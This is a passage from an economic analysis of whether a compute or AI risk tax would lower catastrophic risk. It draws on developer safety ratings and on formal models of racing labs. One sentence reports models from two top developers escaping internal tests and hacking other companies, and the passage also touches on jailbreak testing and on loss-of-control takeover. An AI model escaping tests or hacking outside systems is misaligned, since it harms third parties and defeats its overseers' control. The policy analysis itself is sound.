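| Meta | D+ (1.32) | Not tested | Its own profit, $62 billion in 2024 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | Broken cheaply | SpaceX, its owner since February 2026; xAI raised $20 billion the month before |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | Not tested | Long financed by High-Flyer, its founder's hedge fund |
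| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not tested | Outside investors, including a €1.7 billion round in 2025 |
| Moonshot | Not graded | Not tested | Outside investors, including a round of more than $1 billion in 2024 |

On average, developers with more money get higher grades. The five American developers, which have by far the most money, average 1.78, while DeepSeek and Mistral average 0.40. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria, points in the same direction. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian startup with much less money than the leaders, scored lowest, at 8%.

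However, the ratings behind these averages vary widely among the rich developers. xAI is the clearest example of a developer with weak ratings and plenty of money. The reviewers found no evidence that it has a meaningful safety team, and SpaceX can finance very large training runs. xAI resembles the careless, cash-rich developer in the earlier example because it has few safety costs to reduce its margin. Meta has a D+ rating and one of the largest profits of any company in the world.

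The comparison is similar in China, where Alibaba Cloud, part of one of the country's largest technology companies, scored 0.87 in the index and Z.ai, a much smaller developer, scored 0.88. A tax that forced out Z.ai and spared Alibaba would have favored the wealthier developer even though it was no more careful by this measure.

Google's record is more mixed. It came third in the index, but FAR.AI's testers broke its model's safeguards cheaply. A newer Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, also did worse than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in tests by the security company Gray Swan. The company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance of a single attack getting past the safeguards against chemical weapons at 5.7% for Gemini and 1.4% for Astra. Both models date from November 2026. Google could afford to close that gap.

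Open-weight developers give the screening claim somewhat more support. They give up some of the income they could earn by selling access, and their models tend to do badly in safety tests. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that open-weight models fared worst when they acted as autonomous agents. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* similarly reports that people can manipulate them more easily. DeepSeek, Mistral and Moonshot publish the weights of major models.

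But these three developers are based in China and France. A US compute tax would apply to them only for computing they rent in the United States. The only low-rated developers it would certainly apply to are xAI and Meta, and both can afford it. So none of the eight developers in the table clearly fits the screening claim. A European tax on training would fit the claim better because it would cover Mistral.

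In the break-even formula, Y is the work that the tax removes from less careful developers. If xAI and Meta pay a US tax without training less, Y would be close to zero and would do little to offset displacement. Y would be larger if they trained less, which a rich company may do without coming close to quitting.

Anthropic and OpenAI have the best grades, but they depend on investors' confidence because, unlike Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams, they have no profitable parent to cover their losses. Neither looks close to quitting now. But if investors lost their enthusiasm for AI, a tax that ignored how careful each developer is could strain the finances of Anthropic and OpenAI before it strained Meta's.

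The table also leaves out many of the developers that a tax would be most likely to stop. The Future of Life Institute chose companies mainly for having had some of the most capable models, so the list excludes startups that are still trying to finance their first frontier run and those that gave up. Such startups could be more careless than any company in the index, or they could include safety-focused groups that investors find unattractive, and the ratings don't show which.

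### What the ratings can measure

The index combines 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. The reviewers use mostly public evidence, so they can compare what companies have published, whether outsiders tested a model before release, and whether a company has rules for stopping a dangerous project. Tests like FAR.AI's and Gray Swan's instead measure how a released model behaves under attack.

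Neither kind of rating can measure much of what happens inside a company. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't assess spending on security for model weights, which companies rarely disclose, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. It also has trouble telling poor practice from poor disclosure. Stelling and colleagues score written commitments, which may not match what a company does. Tests of released models don't cover those that developers use only in-house. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, describe models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two top-rated developers, that escaped internal tests and hacked other companies.

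Disclosure may also make the link between money and care look stronger than it is. A large company can pay people to write safety policies and answer questionnaires. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and they took the top five places in the index. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also helps a company's grade directly, because taking part is one of the 37 indicators and the answers give reviewers more to credit.

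Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave xAI a score of 1.17, down by nearly half in about seven months. In that time xAI became part of a much richer company, which is weak evidence against the idea that richer developers are more careful. But this was also the first time xAI did not answer the survey, and the institute had added a new reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

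An AI risk tax is mainly about catastrophe, but the overall grades also cover matters such as watermarks and user privacy. The part of the index closest to the tax's purpose is "existential safety", which covers plans and research for controlling very powerful systems. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade there, a D+, so even the developers that count as careful in this debate are careful only by comparison. Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies failed, including both Meta and Mistral despite the enormous difference in their resources.

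Nobody can calculate the break-even displacement rate from these grades either. Anthropic's score is about four times xAI's, but that doesn't make xAI four times as dangerous per unit of work, any more than a student with a grade average of 4 knows twice as much as one with a 2. The index grades developers' practices, but danger also depends on what they can build. Poor safeguards matter less on a weak model, so a company with an F that is well behind the frontier may create less risk than one with a C at the frontier.

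### Developers that doubt the danger

The V in the exit condition is the developer's own estimate, so two developers with the same chips, staff and cash may respond differently to the same charge. Guerreiro and colleagues built their model around such disagreements, and in that model a charge can have the least effect on the developers that worry least.

The model has a single developer that sells licenses to an AI system over two periods. It can sell to everyone immediately, or try the system on a small group first and then decide whether to sell it widely or withdraw it. Each license benefits its user but may also harm everyone else, by an amount that nobody knows in advance. The developer keeps the whole price of each license but suffers no more of the harm than a single household does. Without a tax, it therefore releases some systems that do more harm than good. The three economists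 assume that the developer is never more worried about the danger than society is, and they judge the outcome by society's estimate of that danger.

One remedy is to make the developer pay for the harm after it happens. This works perfectly if the developer and the regulator agree about the danger, because the developer then expects to pay exactly what the regulator expects the public to lose. Suppose a system would earn $10 billion and a disaster would cost $1 trillion. If the developer and the regulator both put the chance of disaster at 2%, the developer expects a bill of $20 billion and doesn't release the system.

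A developer that puts the chance at 0.1% expects a bill of only $1 billion, so it goes ahead. One that sees no danger ignores the charge. If the regulator's estimate is right, the charge does the least to deter the developers that most need stopping.

The regulator could instead collect the $20 billion before release, based on its own estimate. The developer's optimism would then no longer reduce the tax it expects to pay, and both developers in the example would hold the system back. But a tax paid in advance doesn't fully correct for different beliefs, because each developer uses its own estimate when it considers the harm it might suffer itself. An optimist therefore needs a somewhat higher tax than a worrier to make the same choice.

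Optimism also distorts trials. A trial exposes people to some risk, but it helps show whether the system is safe enough to sell. An optimistic developer expects good results, so it values the trial more and includes more people than the regulator would like. To correct this, the regulator would need to set each developer's tax based on that developer's beliefs. It can't observe those beliefs, and asking doesn't help, because worried developers would pay less and every developer would therefore have a reason to pretend to be worried.

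The regulator must therefore charge every developer the same rate per license. After the trial, a single rate is good enough, because the regulator charges nothing if the system looks beneficial and otherwise takes all the sales revenue so that every developer withdraws. But during the trial, one rate can suit only the average developer. The most optimistic developers still run trials that are too large, and the most worried run trials that are too small.

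A limit on the number of people in the trial solves this problem in the model. Every type of developer would otherwise choose a larger trial than the regulator wants, so they all stop at the limit, whatever they believe. The regulator then approves or rejects the wider release. A tax could achieve the same result if it took all the revenue of any developer that chose a different trial size. The economists' objection therefore applies to taxes with a constant rate, as most proposed AI taxes have. If nobody can reverse a release, as with open weights, the best policy in their model is for the regulator to permit the systems it expects to be beneficial and forbid the rest.

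Their formulas also have an implication for who quits. After the trial, a developer sells the system only if

p − τ > χh

where p is the price of a license, τ is the tax on it and h is the harm per license that the developer expects each household to suffer. χ is 1 if the developer suffers that harm too, and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the price is $10 and the tax is $8. A worried developer that expects to suffer $3 of harm per license withdraws, because only $2 is left after tax. One that expects no harm keeps selling. As a single tax rises, the developers most worried about harm leave first, which is the reverse of the screening claim.

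In the model this effect is tiny, because the developer is one household among millions, and it disappears if χ is 0. It could be larger in reality, because some founders would feel responsible for a catastrophe that killed strangers, and so already count more of the harm than the model allows. That concern discourages them as a tax would, and a government's tax would add to it. Enthusiasm about the rewards works in the same direction. A developer that expects its next model to earn trillions of dollars has such a large V that no realistic tax would make it quit, as long as it can find investors who agree.

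The model doesn't settle the question about displacement. It has only one developer, so it leaves out rivals that might take over the work or feel less competitive pressure if that developer withdrew. Its tax applies to licenses, so it wouldn't reach a laboratory that keeps a model for its own research and sells no licenses. The result also depends on the regulator having the better estimate. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that charging developers for harm after it happens can work well if developers know much more than regulators, the two sides mostly agree about the danger, and the courts can collect damages.

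### Developers that can't pay for the harm

Collecting damages is often difficult because some developers are judgment-proof, meaning they cannot pay the full amount they owe. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell found that such firms take too little care and engage too much in risky activities.

Suppose a $20 million safety program would cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 2% to 1%, saving society $100 million on average. A developer with $10 billion in assets would save the same $100 million in expected damages, so it would pay for the program. A developer with $1 billion can't lose more than that, so it would save only $10 million and skip the program. A developer needs more than $2 billion in assets for the program to save it more than it costs. This is the strongest theoretical reason to expect wealthier developers to be more careful, since it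 would apply even if the people running both companies were equally conscientious.

Limited assets have a similar effect in the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, who assume that a developer's tax in any period can't exceed its sales in that period. Under this limit, the developer with $10 billion in sales would pay at most $10 billion of the $1 trillion in damage. Even if it agreed with the regulator that the chance of disaster was 2%, its expected bill would be $200 million instead of $20 billion, and it would release the system. If it also put the chance at 0.1%, the expected bill would fall to $10 million. The two effects multiply, so a charge due only after a disaster would hardly influence an optimistic developer with limited assets.

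A tax due in advance still affects such a developer, as the screening claim assumes. In the model, it leads to the right decision on wider release even under the limit. When the expected harm exceeds the sales revenue, the tax takes all the revenue, so the developer gains nothing by selling.

The limit still leads a developer to include too many people in trials, even if the developer shares the regulator's view of the danger. Once the tax is taking all the revenue from a trial, adding more people doesn't reduce the developer's income, but it makes the trial more likely to provide useful information.

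Capping the tax at a developer's sales would cause a larger problem for free models, because a developer with no sales would owe nothing. A compute tax avoids this if the government collects it when the developer pays for the chips and still has money.

Paying in advance makes a developer more likely to reconsider whether to train a model, but it doesn't necessarily make the training safer. The developer with $1 billion in assets owes the same compute tax with or without the $20 million safety program, so it still skips the program. Under a tax on assessed risk that charged for the full expected harm, the program would reduce the tax from $200 million to $100 million, and both developers would fund the program. Compulsory insurance could have a similar effect if insurers charged careful developers less. Both policies depend on someone who can tell which developers are careful.

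A flat tax charged in advance can even weaken the incentive to be careful, because it leaves a developer with less to lose. A developer with $2.1 billion in assets would spend $20 million on the safety program, because the program would save it $21 million in expected damages. After a $200 million tax, the developer has $1.9 billion and the program would save it only $19 million, so it cancels the program and keeps training.

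## What happens to safety spending when compute costs more

Many developers that owe a compute tax will pay it and keep training, but the tax may change how careful they are. In the break-even example, a 10% rise in risk per unit of continuing work cancelled the entire benefit of careful developers giving up some of their work.

When compute becomes more expensive, developers may cut safety spending, since customers don't pay for much of it. But the higher price also leads them to build less capable systems, which may be easier to keep safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a formal model in which either effect can be larger. The "safety tax" in its subtitle means the extra cost of making a system safe, not a government tax.

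### A race between two developers

In the model, each developer buys compute at a price r per unit. It uses some of it, Xp, to improve its system's performance and the rest, Xs, to make the system safer. A compute tax raises r, unless the companies that sell or rent out chips absorb the cost. Performance p and safety s then follow from two formulas:

p = B·Xp^β

s = A·Xs^α / p^θ

The variable s measures safety as the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster. If s is 9, those odds are 9 to 1, a 90% chance. A and B are the developer's productivity at each kind of work, and α and β determine how quickly the results grow with compute. If β is 0.5, for example, a developer needs four times the compute to double its performance.

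θ is the safety–performance trade-off. If θ is 1, doubling a system's performance halves its odds of safety unless the developer adds safety compute. If θ is 0, a more capable system is no harder to keep safe. θ can even be negative in markets where only safe products perform well, and Jensen and colleagues suggest self-driving cars as an example.

The developers compete for a prize worth 1. Each one's chance of winning, q, is its share of total performance, so a developer whose system performs twice as well as its only rival's wins two times out of three. However, either developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins. If that happens, nobody gets the prize and each developer also pays a cost d. With σ as the chance that neither causes a disaster, a developer's expected payoff is

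σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xs + Xp)

Both developers spend too little on safety, even by their own standards. A developer's safety work protects its rival's prize as much as its own, and the compute it uses for safety can't help it win. In a blog post, *Safety and performance with competing managers*, Jensen gives an example in which a risky shortcut would triple a developer's payoff but add a 50% chance that everyone gets nothing. If both developers play safe, each gets 1, and if both take the shortcut, each gets 0.75 on average. But if only one takes it, that developer gets 1.5 on average and its rival gets 0.5, so both take the shortcut.

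### When a higher price makes both developers safer

Jensen and colleagues found that if developers are identical, a higher compute price makes disaster less likely only when θ is greater than α/β, meaning that the trade-off is strong compared with how well safety work scales.

To see why, start with how much compute each developer buys. It adds safety compute until a little more would cost as much as it gains. For two identical developers this means

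r·Xs = ασ(½ + d) / (1 + s)

The left side is the developer's spending on safety compute. On the right, ½ + d is what it loses if a disaster happens: an even chance of the prize, plus the disaster cost. The condition for performance compute is

r·Xp = βσ[¼ − θ(½ + d) / (1 + s)]

The ¼ reflects the better chance of winning, and the part after the minus sign is the damage that extra performance does to the developer's own safety.

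A price change can affect the right-hand sides only through s, because σ is the square of s/(1 + s). If s stayed the same, each developer would therefore spend the same amount on each kind of compute as before, and would get less of both, in equal proportion.

Cutting Xs and Xp by the same proportion usually changes s, the odds of safety. Multiplying both inputs by c multiplies s by c^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the developers cut both inputs by 10%, so c is 0.9. If θ is 1.5, the exponent is −0.25 and the odds rise by 2.7%. If θ is 0.5, the exponent is 0.25 and the odds fall by 2.6%. The odds stay the same if θ equals α/β, which is 1 in this example.

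The developers then adjust their mix of safety and performance, which makes the change smaller but doesn't reverse it. The table shows the result if each developer starts with 9-to-1 odds (90%) of avoiding a disaster and would lose only the prize if one happened (d = 0). With two developers, the chance of disaster starts at 19%.

| Safety–performance trade-off (θ) | Chance of disaster before the tax | Compute price up 10% | Compute price doubled |
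|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.0% | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| 1 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 1.5 | 19.0% | 18.8% | 17.5% |

When the price of compute rises by 10%, both developers buy less safety compute in every row of the table. They cut it by 9.9% when θ is 1.5, the case where safety improves, but by only 8.0% when θ is 0.5. The amount of compute developers devote to safety is therefore a poor measure of whether a tax is working.

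The top row also shows how a tax could backfire even if no work moves to other developers. After the 10% price increase, each developer uses about 9% less compute, but risk per unit of compute rises by about 12%, so total risk goes up. In the bottom row, risk falls because developers are building systems that are easier to keep safe, although they are no more careful by nature.

These changes are small for such large price increases, but their size depends on the numbers chosen for the example, and their direction is more reliable. Jensen and colleagues could not prove most of their claims with algebra, so they solved the model on a computer for many combinations of parameters and accepted a claim if it held every time. They describe the results as robust observations rather than strict mathematics. The scaling argument is a separate reason to trust the result about direction.

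### How strong is the trade-off?

Nobody knows whether θ is above α/β for frontier AI. Jensen acknowledges in the same blog post that the model doesn't give the true values, but thinks it's reasonable to expect a simple system to be easier to make safe than an advanced one. That suggests θ is positive, but a higher price helps only if θ is above α/β, which is 1 when α and β are equal.

Some evidence suggests that safety can keep pace as models grow. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues, who found that training language models to be harmless scales with model size about as well as training them to be helpful. If so, cheaper compute could make AI safer and a tax could make it more dangerous. But training a chatbot to refuse bad requests is very different from controlling a system more capable than the people overseeing it. The trade-off may be mild for harmlessness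 but severe for control, which is the main purpose of an AI risk tax.

The value of α matters just as much. Suppose safety work gains little from extra chips because it depends on the ideas and judgment of a few researchers. If α is 0.25 and β is 0.5, a higher compute price improves safety whenever θ is above 0.5.

In the model, though, safety work uses only compute. Real developers also pay security engineers, testers and outside auditors, and a compute tax doesn't raise their wages. The tax should therefore make safety cheaper relative to performance, which would strengthen the case for it. But a developer short of cash might still lay off testers to pay for compute.

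The condition also applies to the long-run fall in the price of compute. If θ is above α/β, each generation of cheaper chips makes the race more dangerous, and a tax that kept the price from falling would prevent some of the added danger. If θ is below α/β, the same tax would hold back an improvement in safety.

### Charging the careful developer more

A tax that only some developers pay raises r for them and not for their rivals. In many versions of the model, if one of two developers has to pay more, it should not be the careless one.

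How a developer responds to prices depends on why it is careful. Jensen and colleagues use "safety-conscious" in one part of their paper for a developer that would lose more from a disaster (a higher d), and elsewhere for one that believes safety is hard to achieve (that is, that A is low).

Jensen's post *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors* finds that raising the price for the safety-conscious developer, which has more to lose from a disaster, is safer than raising it for its rival. The table gives a worked example with α and β at 0.5. In a disaster, the careless developer loses only its chance of the prize (d = 0), while the careful one also loses an amount equal to the whole prize (d = 1). A differs between the two columns, so the comparison is between rows.

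| Who pays 50% more for compute | Chance of disaster if θ = 0.5 | Chance of disaster if θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16.0% | 15.0% |
| The careful developer | 16.2% | 14.4% |
| The careless developer | 16.9% | 14.8% |

With the weaker trade-off, any price increase is harmful, as it is when the developers are identical, but charging the careful developer does the least damage. With the stronger trade-off, any increase helps, and charging the careful developer helps most. Jensen's post swaps the labels of these two cases at one point, but the results it describes match the condition in the paper.

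This happens because the developers respond differently to competition. When θ is 0.5 and the careless developer pays more for compute, it cuts safety spending as it struggles to keep up, and its chance of causing a disaster rises from 9.8% to 10.8%. The careful developer's chance falls only slightly, from 6.9% to 6.8%.

When the careful developer pays more for compute, its chance of causing a disaster rises by less, from 6.9% to 7.4%, because it has so much to lose. Its careless rival then faces weaker competition, so it spends more on safety and less on performance, and its chance of causing a disaster falls from 9.8% to 9.5%.

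The careless developer's chance of winning rises from 52% to 57%, but it uses about 1% less compute than before and takes up none of the work that the careful developer gives up. This is nearly the opposite of the displacement claim. A real rival might not ease off in this way, and might instead see a chance to take the lead for good.

The ranking doesn't always hold. Jensen and colleagues tested discounts instead of taxes, but for small changes from a common price, when one developer is the better choice for a discount, the other is the better choice for a surcharge. They found that giving the discount to the developer with more to lose is the worse choice when θ is low, but that either choice can be better when θ is higher.

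In one example, one developer has twice as much to lose as the other, and whichever gets the discount pays half price for compute. The discount does more for safety if it goes to the less worried developer, however strong the trade-off. When safety work is ten times as productive and performance work half as productive, giving the discount to the more worried developer does more for safety at high values of θ. A discount for the more worried developer tends to work better when safety is cheap to produce, when performance is expensive, and when compute is expensive before the discount.

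### When the careless developer thinks safety is easy

The case for charging the careful developer more is weakest when its rival sees almost no danger. Such a rival believes that A is very high, so a little safety compute will solve the problem. Reducing the competition it faces achieves little, because it doesn't think it needs more safety and won't buy much even when it can afford to.

In that case, who wins may matter most. Suppose only the winner can cause a disaster, for example because only the most capable system is powerful enough. If it won, the careful developer's system would cause a disaster 5% of the time, and the careless developer's would 50% of the time. If each has an even chance of winning, the total risk is 27.5%. If a tax on the careless developer reduces its chance of winning to 40%, the total risk falls to 23%, even if neither developer changes its safety work.

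Jensen and colleagues found that when only the winner can cause a disaster and the developers disagree enough about how hard safety is, it is better to help the one that thinks safety is hard, whatever the other parameters are. This implies a higher tax on the careless developer, which thinks safety is easier. If they disagree only moderately, helping the careless developer can still be better, because easing the competition leads it to do some safety work.

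The finding doesn't hold if every developer can cause a disaster. In the example, the combined risk would then be 52.5% regardless of who was more likely to win, because the careless developer's system would be just as dangerous in second place. A tax on the careless developer could reduce that risk only by changing how it builds its system.

Which assumption is better depends on the kind of disaster. A system that escapes human control and takes over would probably have to be one of the most capable in the world, so the winner matters most. A less capable system could be enough to help someone make a biological weapon, and several developers could reach that level. A tax on careless developers is therefore easier to defend as protection against loss of control than against misuse.

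Real developers can be careful in both senses at once. A company's founders may expect a catastrophe to destroy everything they value and also think that preventing one is difficult. The model gives no simple rule for such a developer, and a government would have to guess which motive was stronger.

### When one developer is ahead

A tax with a high threshold falls mainly on the leaders, whether or not they are careful. In the model, a leader is a developer with a higher B, meaning it gets more performance from the same compute. Jensen and colleagues asked whether a discount should go to the leader or the laggard.

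The answer again depends on θ. If the trade-off is weak, both developers are willing to invest in safety, and the main danger is that one falls too far behind and cuts corners. A discount for the laggard is then safer because it narrows the gap. If the trade-off is strong, evenly matched developers push each other to cut corners, so it is safer to help the leader, which can then slow down and spend more on safety. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the leader is better whenever θ is above −1, which includes every case where more capable systems are harder to keep safe.

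A tax with a high threshold falls mainly on the leading developer. Its supporters presumably think that more capable systems are much harder to keep safe, because a higher compute price reduces risk only in that case. But if they are right, the same surcharge would reduce risk more if it fell on a lagging developer. Taxing the leader would also narrow its advantage and make the race closer. The tax could still reduce risk overall, because any price increase reduces risk when the trade-off between capability and safety is strong enough.

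Critics of the tax usually have in mind a leader that is also careful, a case covered in Jensen's post on safety-conscious developers. At low and high values of θ, it is still better to charge the careful leader more, but in a range between them the laggard should pay more. That range narrows as the leader becomes more careful relative to its rival. If the careful developer is behind, it should always pay more.

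If a disaster would harm developers beyond losing them the prize, making compute cheap enough for a single developer can bring the chance of avoiding one as close to 100% as desired. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it can stop worrying about performance and put its compute into safety. A smaller discount for the same developer can make things worse, because its rivals can still compete and will cut back on safety to do so. A large discount works this way only if the favored developer wants performance solely to win. A developer eager to build powerful AI for its own sake would keep pushing ahead even without rivals.

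In his summary of *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety. He prefers discounts that depend on passing a safety audit.

### What the model leaves out

The most important omission from Jensen and colleagues' model is that it doesn't let developers enter or quit, and they warn that it is likely to describe such cases poorly. In the model, a careless developer facing a huge tax always buys at least a little performance, and spends less on safety to do so, instead of shutting down.

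The screening claim concerns the possibility that a tax makes careless developers quit. In the example with θ at 0.5, charging the careless developer 50% more raises the chance of disaster from 16.0% to 16.9%. But if a heavier tax made it quit, only the careful developer's risk would remain, and that was 6.9% even when it faced a competitor. So a tax on careless developers could increase the risk if it is too small to drive them out, but greatly reduce it if it is large enough. The argument for charging the careful developer more applies only to rivals that will stay in the race.

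The model also has no market for chips, so the price each developer pays doesn't depend on what the other buys. If it did, a careful developer that used less compute would lower the price for the careless one, which would also face an easier race. The lower price would make the careless developer even safer if the trade-off were weak, but more dangerous if it were strong.

Real developers can also respond by giving their customers less. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) treats serving customers as a third use of compute, alongside capability and safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking extra safety compute from customers with taking it from capability research. A taxed developer could similarly raise prices or slow its service without changing its research. It would lose some revenue, but neither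 its safety nor its development speed would change much at first.

### More competitors, fewer resources

Jensen and colleagues assume that developers can buy as much compute as they want at the going price, but many can't. A developer that can't raise more money will spend all it has, and a tax reduces what that money buys.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which reduces the chance that AGI leads to catastrophe.

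When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. A tax can therefore also raise or lower risk by changing the number of firms. If it leads one firm to quit, the others could become safer, provided the tax doesn't attract new firms to replace it. A tax that moves work from one large company to five startups below the threshold could raise risk even if the startups care just as much about safety, because more firms would be competing.

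Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at a critical number of firms. Firms expect AGI to be worth having when there are fewer of them than this, but when there are more, they race even though they expect it to do them more harm than good.

A firm can have reason to race to build AGI even when winning has a negative expected value, because losing can be worse. Suppose that a firm gains 10 if it builds AGI first without a catastrophe, and that every firm loses 10 if there is a catastrophe, whoever causes it. If the chance of catastrophe is 40%, winning is worth 6 − 4, or 2. If there are more firms and the chance is 60%, winning is worth 4 − 6, or −2. But losing to an equally dangerous rival is worth −6, since the firm faces the same risk of catastrophe without any chance of the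 prize. The firm would therefore rather win than let the rival win, though it would prefer that nobody built AGI.

These incentives probably explain why extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms but reduce it when there are many. With few firms, each expects success to be valuable and has a reason to protect it, so it spends some of any extra resources on safety. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, says more resources can improve safety in this case because firms have room to pursue both speed and safety. With many firms, extra resources make every rival faster and bring a bad outcome closer. A firm then gains little by holding back, so it puts more into speed to have at least a chance of winning.

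A tax that reduces every firm's resources would always delay AGI. It would also make AGI safer if many firms were competing, but more dangerous if only a few were, and then the benefit of the delay would have to outweigh the added danger. Dziuda told the Harris School that "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources". She suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

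A tax could make the poorest entrants quit. The government would then have to lower the tax on the remaining firms, because the same rate could become harmful once few were left. Whether the industry is above or below the critical number of firms depends on what firms privately expect AGI to be worth to them, so nobody can tell from a list of companies.

In the paper's abstract and the Harris School's account, the number of private firms and their resources vary, but their caution does not. The only more cautious developer is a proposed government project that would put safety ahead of speed, and the economists think it could encourage private firms to be more careful. The research therefore supports the idea that a more crowded race is more dangerous. It offers little evidence on whether the danger rises when work moves from a careful firm to a careless one.

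Other models give conflicting results on whether more competitors increase risk-taking. Gan also found that adding labs makes each one race harder. But in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), by Polborn, who co-wrote the AGI paper, adding players makes everyone less reckless. The players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. They may value the prize differently, but in equilibrium they all choose the same level of activity, and only the most reckless player determines which levels are possible. If AI development resembles that race, a tax that drove out a careful developer would leave the most reckless one in place with fewer competitors, and the remaining developers could take greater risks.

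## How rivals respond when a careful developer slows down

If only one developer owes a tax, the effect on risk depends on how its rivals respond. They might speed up to take the lead, or slow down because the race has become less urgent. No government has tried such a tax, but a careful developer that slows down by choice puts its rivals in much the same position. The main difference is that this developer can put all the money it saves into safety, while a taxed developer has to send some of it to the government.

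### What developers have promised

Leaders of frontier companies mostly say they would slow down if others did. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that such a deal would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce a formal model of the problem. In the 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

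In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, as *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) notes.

Developers' written policies can make their caution depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that relaxing them would not add much to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

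Anthropic once promised to pause training if its safety measures fell short of a set standard. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy to separate the steps it will take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. A decision to delay development would now depend partly on whether Anthropic is ahead of its competitors.

A tax on careful developers could do more harm if it let a less careful rival take the lead. Anthropic would then have less reason to hold back, and OpenAI might be free to relax its safeguards. The careful developers would create more risk per unit of the work they still did.

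### A race between three labs

Gan models three identical labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 5% of its compute for safety research, chooses how much to use for capability research, and serves customers with the rest. More capability research ends the period sooner but leaves less time for safety research to reduce the danger. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three.

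If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth 3B. Each month of lead over a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating that rival to the prize by about 1.08, so a year's lead multiplies them by 2.5.

When all three labs race, each spends 50% of its compute on capability research, takeoff lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a rule made all three adopt the pace that is best for them as a group, each would spend 0.06% of its compute on capability research, takeoff would last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

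The labs race because each one demands a large safety gain before it will accept a delay. A racing lab accepts another month only if the delay reduces the industry's total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

For small risks, the total hazard is about equal to the probability of catastrophe. The formula uses the number of labs (N), the monthly discount rate (r = 0.25%), how much a month's lead helps (κ = 0.075), and the prize's share of everything the labs could win (π = 0.5). With three labs, it gives about 8.3% per month, whereas the group as a whole would accept a month's delay for a hazard reduction of only 0.25%. Most of the difference comes from the labs' competition for the prize, which accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points.

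Gan then has one lab slow down while its rivals choose their own pace. If that lab adopts the pace that is best for the group, the rivals cut their research from 50% to 35% of their compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction that a rule for all three labs would achieve. A milder slowdown achieves a similar share.

| Research share of the lab that slows down | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe if one lab slows down | Chance if all three do | Share of the common rule's benefit |
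|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Most of the 18-point fall in the top row comes from the restrained lab's own work. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, the chance of catastrophe would have been about 61%, so their slower pace accounts for only 4 of the 18 points.

The restrained lab stops using about half its compute for capability research. Its two rivals also cut back, together giving up another 30% of one lab's compute. The displacement rate is therefore about minus 60%.

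### When rivals speed up instead

When one lab slows down, its rivals become more likely to win the prize. They then have more to lose from a catastrophe, which gives them a reason to slow down too. But a month's lead raises a lab's chance of winning most when that chance is near one half. With three or more evenly matched labs, each starts below one half, so a better chance of winning moves the rivals closer to the point where a lead helps most, which also gives them a reason to speed up.

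In Gan's example, the restrained lab falls so far behind that each rival's chance of winning rises from a third to nearly a half. The value each rival can expect if there is no catastrophe rises from 2B to 2.5B. The value of an extra month's lead also rises, from 0.05B to about 0.056B, but it falls from 2.5% to 2.25% of that expected value, so the rivals slow down.

Rivals would speed up if the prize were small enough. If it were worth half of B instead of three times B, the value of an extra month's lead would rise from 0.71% to 0.75% of a rival's expected payoff.

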